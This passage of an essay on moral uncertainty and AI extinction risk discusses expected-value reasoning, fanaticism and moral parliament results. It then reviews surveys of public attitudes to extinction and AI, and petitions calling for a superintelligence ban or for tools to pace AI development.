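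With realistic numbers, even a small credence in the total view can be enough to favour reducing extinction risk. Suppose humanity can expect to last another million years, with seven billion people born each century, and the present generation can give up 0.1% of its lifetime well-being to lower the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000. The sacrifice is equivalent to losing seven million lives. On the total view, it protects the equivalent of 700 million future lives, so the net gain is 99 times the sacrifice. A person should therefore favour the sacrifice if her credence in the total view is more than about 1% of her credence in the present-people view.

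This result depends heavily on how long humanity can expect to last. If humanity instead faces a 10% risk of extinction in every century, as in Thorstad's model, surviving the immediate danger brings only about nine more centuries. The sacrifice then protects about 630,000 future lives in expectation, fewer than the seven million lives it gives up, so it is wrong even on the total view. Greaves and Ord also assume that the two theories put the same value on benefits to people now alive. If the donor equalises the theories' variance or range instead, swamping becomes much harder.

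Theories other than the total view can also swamp the rest. Greaves and Ord think few plausible theories imply that preventing extinction becomes worse as the possible future population grows. But negative utilitarianism does imply this for someone who expects every century to contain terrible suffering. Suppose our donor moves 0.05 of her credence from the present-people view to this theory, which gives AI risk a score of −5,000. The expected score of AI risk drops from 202 to about −48, making it the worst of the three causes. High stakes can therefore count against preventing extinction as well as for it, and the result may depend on small credences that she can hardly estimate.

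Greaves and Ord accept that some readers will take swamping as a reason to reject expected choiceworthiness. They agree that a tiny credence in the view that it is good to set cats on fire should not decide what anyone does. But they think an honest enquirer should have at least 1% credence in the total view, and they compare acting on that credence to insuring a house against fire, which is sensible even though the owner will probably never make a claim.

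That is a good reply if the only small probability is the donor's credence in the theory. But her score of 1,000 may itself come from a one-in-a-million chance of saving an enormous future, and a 20% credence in the total view doesn't make that chance any larger. She could take the total view seriously and still refuse to base her decision on such remote chances.

### Can she ignore extreme claims?

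Uncertainty about morality makes fanaticism worse, because a tiny credence in a theory can determine what someone should do, just as a tiny chance of success can. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine someone who is nearly certain that she should pay for malaria nets but can't quite rule out a religion on which another charity saves souls from damnation. If saving a soul is astronomically more valuable than saving a life, a minute credence in that religion is enough to redirect her money.

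Even ordinary theories have extreme versions. Suppose someone gives 10% credence to contractualism and 0.1% to a version on which everything matters 100,000 times as much. The extreme version then has 1,000 times the influence of the ordinary one. She could give the extreme version a much lower credence, but the multiplier could also be much larger, such as a trillion. To limit the influence of such versions, her credence would have to fall at least as fast as the multiplier grows.

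She could ignore credences below some threshold, as some people ignore very small chances, but any threshold seems arbitrary. She could instead put an upper limit on the value of any outcome. Saving one more person would then count for less merely because she had already saved others, which is hard to accept.

The Stanford Encyclopedia also gives an argument in favour of fanaticism. Suppose one can either help one person for certain, chosen at random from a million, or take a one-in-a-million chance of helping all of them slightly more. Each person has the same chance of being helped either way, but would be helped slightly more if the gamble succeeded, so each should prefer the gamble. It would be odd to refuse an option that is better for everyone. By the same reasoning, with a large enough group, one should give up a certain benefit for an arbitrarily small chance of a larger one.

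The arguments against fanaticism are also strong. A fanatic may prefer a gamble to every one of its possible results, and may even give something up to avoid useful information. Bargaining avoids the problem in the donor's case by limiting the total view to a fifth of her money, whether it gives AI risk 1,000 points or a trillion. But if the stakes really are that high, she has given four fifths of her money to less important things.

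### Results from a moral parliament tool

Marcus Davis, who heads the research organisation Rethink Priorities, used its moral parliament tool to test how much the method of dividing money among causes affects the result. In *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments* (2025), he compares methods using three causes: global health and development, animal welfare, and global catastrophic risks, which include threats other than AI.

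He gave the tool nine hypothetical projects, three for each cause. In one version, he gave every moral theory in the tool equal credence. In others, he left out Nietzscheanism, included only consequentialist theories, or gave more credence to some theories than to others. He then repeated the exercise with a tenth project, which aimed to reduce the worst methods of pest control.

With the same moral beliefs and facts, each of the three causes received at least 75% of the money under some method, and sometimes nearly all of it. Davis concludes that the method may matter more than the ethics, particularly for someone who gives no theory much credence. When he included only consequentialist theories, adding the pest-control project changed the Borda rule's results substantially but changed the other methods' results only marginally. He also found that a small amount of risk aversion can dramatically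 change the results, usually in favour of health and animals.

Adding projects can change the Borda result. Suppose our donor adds two pandemic projects. The total view ranks both between AI risk and health, the present-people view ranks them between AI risk and animals, and the animal-focused view gives them zero. On the total view, AI risk beats both new projects and health loses to both. On the present-people view, AI risk and health gain equally. AI risk's score rises to 1.5 and health's to 1.1, so AI risk overtakes health, although the donor has learned nothing new about either.

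Davis's results show that it is a mistake to call a cause best "under moral uncertainty" without naming the method and the options. They are not evidence about how often AI risk comes out best, because the projects in the tool are not real charities and few people would give every theory equal credence.

Davis also doubts that anyone should be confident in a particular method for combining moral theories. He compares the problem to a decades-long dispute among biologists over ten theories of how life began, with little prospect of decisive evidence. An outsider should not give any of those theories a probability much above 10%, and even a specialist should hardly go above 20%. He thinks there is even less reason for confidence about how to combine moral theories, because systematic work on the question began only around 2000. He denies that this makes every charity as good as any other, because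 a donor can still reject one that pursues the same aim less efficiently than another.

Applying the same approach to the methods themselves leads to a regress. If the donor is unsure whether to use equal variance or bargaining, she needs a method for choosing between them, and she may be unsure about that method too. Weatherson thinks this defeats the whole project. Philip Trammell has shown that, under fairly strong assumptions, the recommendations converge at higher and higher levels of the regress, so she could become sure what to do without becoming sure of the method. Andrew Sepielli argues more modestly that taking some of one's uncertainty into account may be better than ignoring all of it.

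### Funders that divide money among worldviews

Some large funders already divide their money in a similar way. Kaczmarek and colleagues cite Open Philanthropy, which has directed the giving of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Under its policy of "worldview diversification", Open Philanthropy divides its credence among several worldviews and sets aside some money for each. Kaczmarek and colleagues find its stated reasons somewhat imprecise, but think it appears to apply the proportional idea to billions of dollars.

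A worldview in this sense combines moral and factual beliefs. One might include the beliefs that future people matter and that AI is dangerous, and another the beliefs that only people now alive matter and that donors should trust measured results. This makes it harder to tell how much of a funder's split between causes comes from moral uncertainty. A funder that was sure of the total view might still divide its money because it doubted its estimates of the danger from AI, or because the best projects in each field could use only a limited amount.

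Limits on how much money a field can absorb are another reason not to follow credences mechanically. If a funder with $1 billion to give this year put 30% into campaigns against factory farming, that would more than quadruple current global spending on them. The later grants would probably do much less good than the earlier ones, so the representative of the animal-focused view might prefer to spread her money over several years. Our donor can give 30% of $5,500 to the same campaigns without running into this problem.

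## How far people with different values share the concern

A funder that divides its money among worldviews is one decision-maker unsure which of them is right, whereas a campaign or an election involves many people, most of them fairly settled in what they care about. A Thomist, a mother of two and a utilitarian can support the same law for different reasons, without a moral parliament to weigh their views. Their agreement may not extend to other proposals. For example, the utilitarian might support delaying AI by 20 years while the mother, whose son has an incurable disease, opposes it.

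Psychologists and pollsters have measured what people think about extinction and about AI. Their results show which arguments people find convincing but are not evidence that those arguments are sound.

### Is extinction much worse than near-extinction?

For *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber questioned 2,507 people in the UK and the US. In a preliminary study of 183 Americans, 78% judged human extinction to be bad. On average, they felt strongly that it needs to be prevented and thought funding this work was somewhat more important than funding areas such as education and health care.

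In the main study, which Shulman and Thornley cite, Schubert and colleagues adapted a comparison from Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, and those participants then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and everyone dying. The researchers counted people who chose the second difference as finding extinction uniquely bad. Other groups answered the same question with a changed scenario or an added prompt.

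| Version of the question | UK public | US public |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Unless humanity dies out, it will enjoy a very long and far better future | 77% | 67% |

The American result for sterility could be due to chance, but the other increases are statistically significant. Among Oxford students, the share who found extinction uniquely bad was 37% without a prompt and 77% with the promise of a utopia. Of the 28 people who had named existential risk as their most important cause, 24 found extinction uniquely bad without a prompt.

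Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and neglect the long-term consequences. That is plausible, but the reminder told participants to "remember to consider" those consequences, which some may have taken as a hint about the right answer. The 77% figure also applies only to a guaranteed utopia, while the Americans in the preliminary study expected a future roughly as good as the present. Someone who argues from the far future therefore has to convince most people that it will be good and that it matters, which is unnecessary when arguing from eight billion early deaths.

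The 23% also excludes anyone who cares about humanity's future but not enough to call the second difference greater. In a world of eight billion people, the first catastrophe kills 6.4 billion and the second kills 1.6 billion more. Someone who thinks that losing humanity's future is as bad as another 4 billion deaths would treat the second difference as equivalent to 5.6 billion deaths, and so would still call the first greater.

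### A priority, but behind health care

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that people's reasons for thinking extinction bad include concern for the future. The reasons Americans endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. About two thirds of participants in the US and China called extinction within 100 years bad, fewer than one in ten called it good, and the rest thought it neither.

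How highly people prioritise the problem depends on whether they rank it against other issues. Of 185 Americans, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be "the very highest priority" of governments and society. But when 251 others ranked eight issues, it came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead only of transport and car crashes. The median participant in the first group also thought that 11% of the world's income should go to reducing the risk, eleven times what Ord proposes as an eventual goal, though participants didn't have to pay anything themselves.

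The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5% and thought it would have to be 30% to make prevention the top priority. In a sample of 143 Chinese participants, the figures were 15% and 40%. Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities in two experiments:

- They asked some of 1,000 Americans to consider first how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be to become the top priority. This lowered the probability people required for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%. But on a scale from −3 (strongly favour everyday issues) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction), the average was 0.64, compared with 0.54 for those who had skipped the question about the city. The difference could easily be chance.
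- They gave some of 568 other Americans a short course in multiplying an event's probability by its stakes. The average on the same scale was −0.69 with the course and −0.68 without it.

Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed. But participants leaned slightly towards preventing extinction in one experiment and towards everyday issues in the other, two months later, so their answers may depend on what they had just been thinking about. Either way, participants were not persuaded by the arithmetic behind much of the longtermist case. Some may simply care more about helping people who are suffering now, though Coleman and colleagues say they did not examine this possibility rigorously.

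### Who worries about AI

Those studies covered extinction from any cause, and none is more recent than March 2024. Results from polls about AI in particular vary widely with the wording. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 63% of 2,064 adults polled for Politico earlier that month saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed in May and June thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI.

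A person can be concerned about something and still think it unlikely, which probably explains much of the gap between 73% and 27%. People also worry about different dangers. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents harming it on their own.

Political differences have grown. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity, compared with 61% and 44% in 2026. Few people change their moral theory in three years, so the increase among liberals more likely reflects news and party politics. In the Politico poll, though, the same share of voters on each side, 17%, thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

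The evidence on age is mixed. A poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. A Pew Research Center survey (2026) asked whether people were more concerned than excited about AI in general, and found similar levels of concern among adults under 30 and over 65. Bostrom's models imply that the young have more reason to want AI delayed, but the greater concern in the first poll does not show that young people reasoned this way, because many of them also fear for their jobs.

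There is only weak evidence on whether religious people share the concern. Clearer Thinking, which publishes research on how people reason, asked Americans about 16 possible harms from AI. The answers date from October 2025, according to Travis M.'s technical report. Personal characteristics explained only 8% of the differences in overall concern, and only spirituality and being a woman had more than a negligible effect. Spirituality is too vague a measure to show whether Christians share Riedener's reasons. Of the 16 harms, people worried least about the suffering of AI systems themselves, so the argument for AI work based on the mistreatment of machines has few supporters so far.

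### Worry, policy and sacrifice

Worrying about AI, supporting a policy and giving something up for it are different things, so a high figure for one is little evidence of high figures for the others.

| What people said | Share | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| They are concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows AI down | 86% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
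| Developers should pause AI to reduce the risks | 48% | Politico, in The Blaze |
| Companies should stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety | 30% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| AI is one of their two most important issues | 6% | The Argument |

More Americans support safety standards than worry about human survival, so at least 13% want the standards without sharing the worry. They may have deepfakes or unsafe chatbots in mind. A coalition needs this kind of agreement, because people can vote for independent testing without believing in an AI takeover.

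The 86% figure is weak evidence that people would make sacrifices, though. Slower AI isn't a sacrifice for someone who already thinks it is moving too fast, as 64% of Americans do, according to the Los Angeles Times. A harder test would be to ask whether people would pay $10 a month, the approximate price of Shulman and Thornley's package, or wait several more years for a cancer drug.

The Argument found that a quarter of voters think extinction from AI is likely but do not put AI among their top two issues. Its headline claim that they "don't care" goes too far, because people who feel unable to affect the danger can take it seriously and reasonably give their attention to something else. Ron Theusch, a truck driver who spoke to the Los Angeles Times, mentioned the killer robots of *Terminator* but said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He said of AI's development,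 "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Participants in the study by Coleman and colleagues likewise thought governments could do much more than ordinary citizens to reduce the risk of extinction.

Public opinion matters to the question of consent. Häggström wants elections in which voters understand the risk and decide whether to accept it. Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of American voters oppose building superintelligent AI. Polls fall well short of such elections, but this opposition would make it hard for a company to claim that the public has agreed to the risk.

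### Jobs, children or extinction

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs ranked as the most compelling, followed by those about children. Existential risk ranked last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

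The method measures which messages people prefer, so a message can come last and still persuade many people. It also measures what people say would move them, and nobody checked whether they later signed a petition. Each theme had only three messages, so a single bad one can distort the result, as a message about an AI therapist did for mental health. Because the themes are topics, the test can't show whether an appeal to duty would work better than an appeal to future generations.

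Trippenbach and colleagues recommend campaigning on AI's effects on jobs and children to build public demand for regulation that also reduces the larger risks. This works only if the same rules address both sets of concerns. Independent testing of new models might do so, but retraining truck drivers or setting age limits for chatbots would do nothing to stop an AI takeover, even if these policies brought many people into the movement.

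Some critics worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this with 10,800 people in the US and UK. Some participants read five news items about existential risk, others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated various risks.

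In the first experiment, reading about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and also raised their ratings for present harms by 0.18 points. The second experiment gave the critics some support, because the same kind of reading lowered the perceived impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. The drop did not appear in the third and largest experiment. In all three experiments, people rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

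Reading about extinction probably won't stop a person from worrying about bias. But participants in the experiments read only five headlines, which is very different from years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also points out that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Even if people raise their ratings of both problems, a foundation still can't spend the same dollar on both.

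### Two statements and what they asked for

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that companies can develop superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports doing so (the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, as a signatory. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, over 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates and several religious leaders.

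Signatories had varied reasons. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* mentions economic upheaval, loss of human control, threats to civil liberties and possible extinction. A signatory needed to share only one of these concerns. The demand was short but strong enough that someone who expects superintelligence to save his life might refuse to sign, even if he agreed with every warning. Signatories could also read it differently. One, writing in Asia Times, described it as an "unequivocal call for a global ban", while others may have signed because of the conditions for lifting the ban.

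Political opponents have cooperated in person too. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* describes a September 2026 forum in Washington whose main speakers were Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. Sanders complained that a few very rich people were making almost all the decisions about AI, an objection that would apply even if AI posed no risk of extinction.

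The company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked for much less. MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) quotes their request that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that these tools would be for slowing down if that ever became necessary; the signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

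This allowed people who were still building the technology to sign. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures by early August, and Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* names Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the signatories. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company. Its explanation, quoted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, was that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Its head, Sam Altman, gave a more immediate reason after the Hugging Face breach, saying that society might need time to "harden" against new capabilities (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

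Someone who wants superintelligence soon, with a short pause before launch, could sign this letter alongside someone who hopes for a pause of decades, because both plans depend on tools for pausing. Once governments had those tools, the two signatories would have to decide when to use them and for how long, and their different reasons would matter again.
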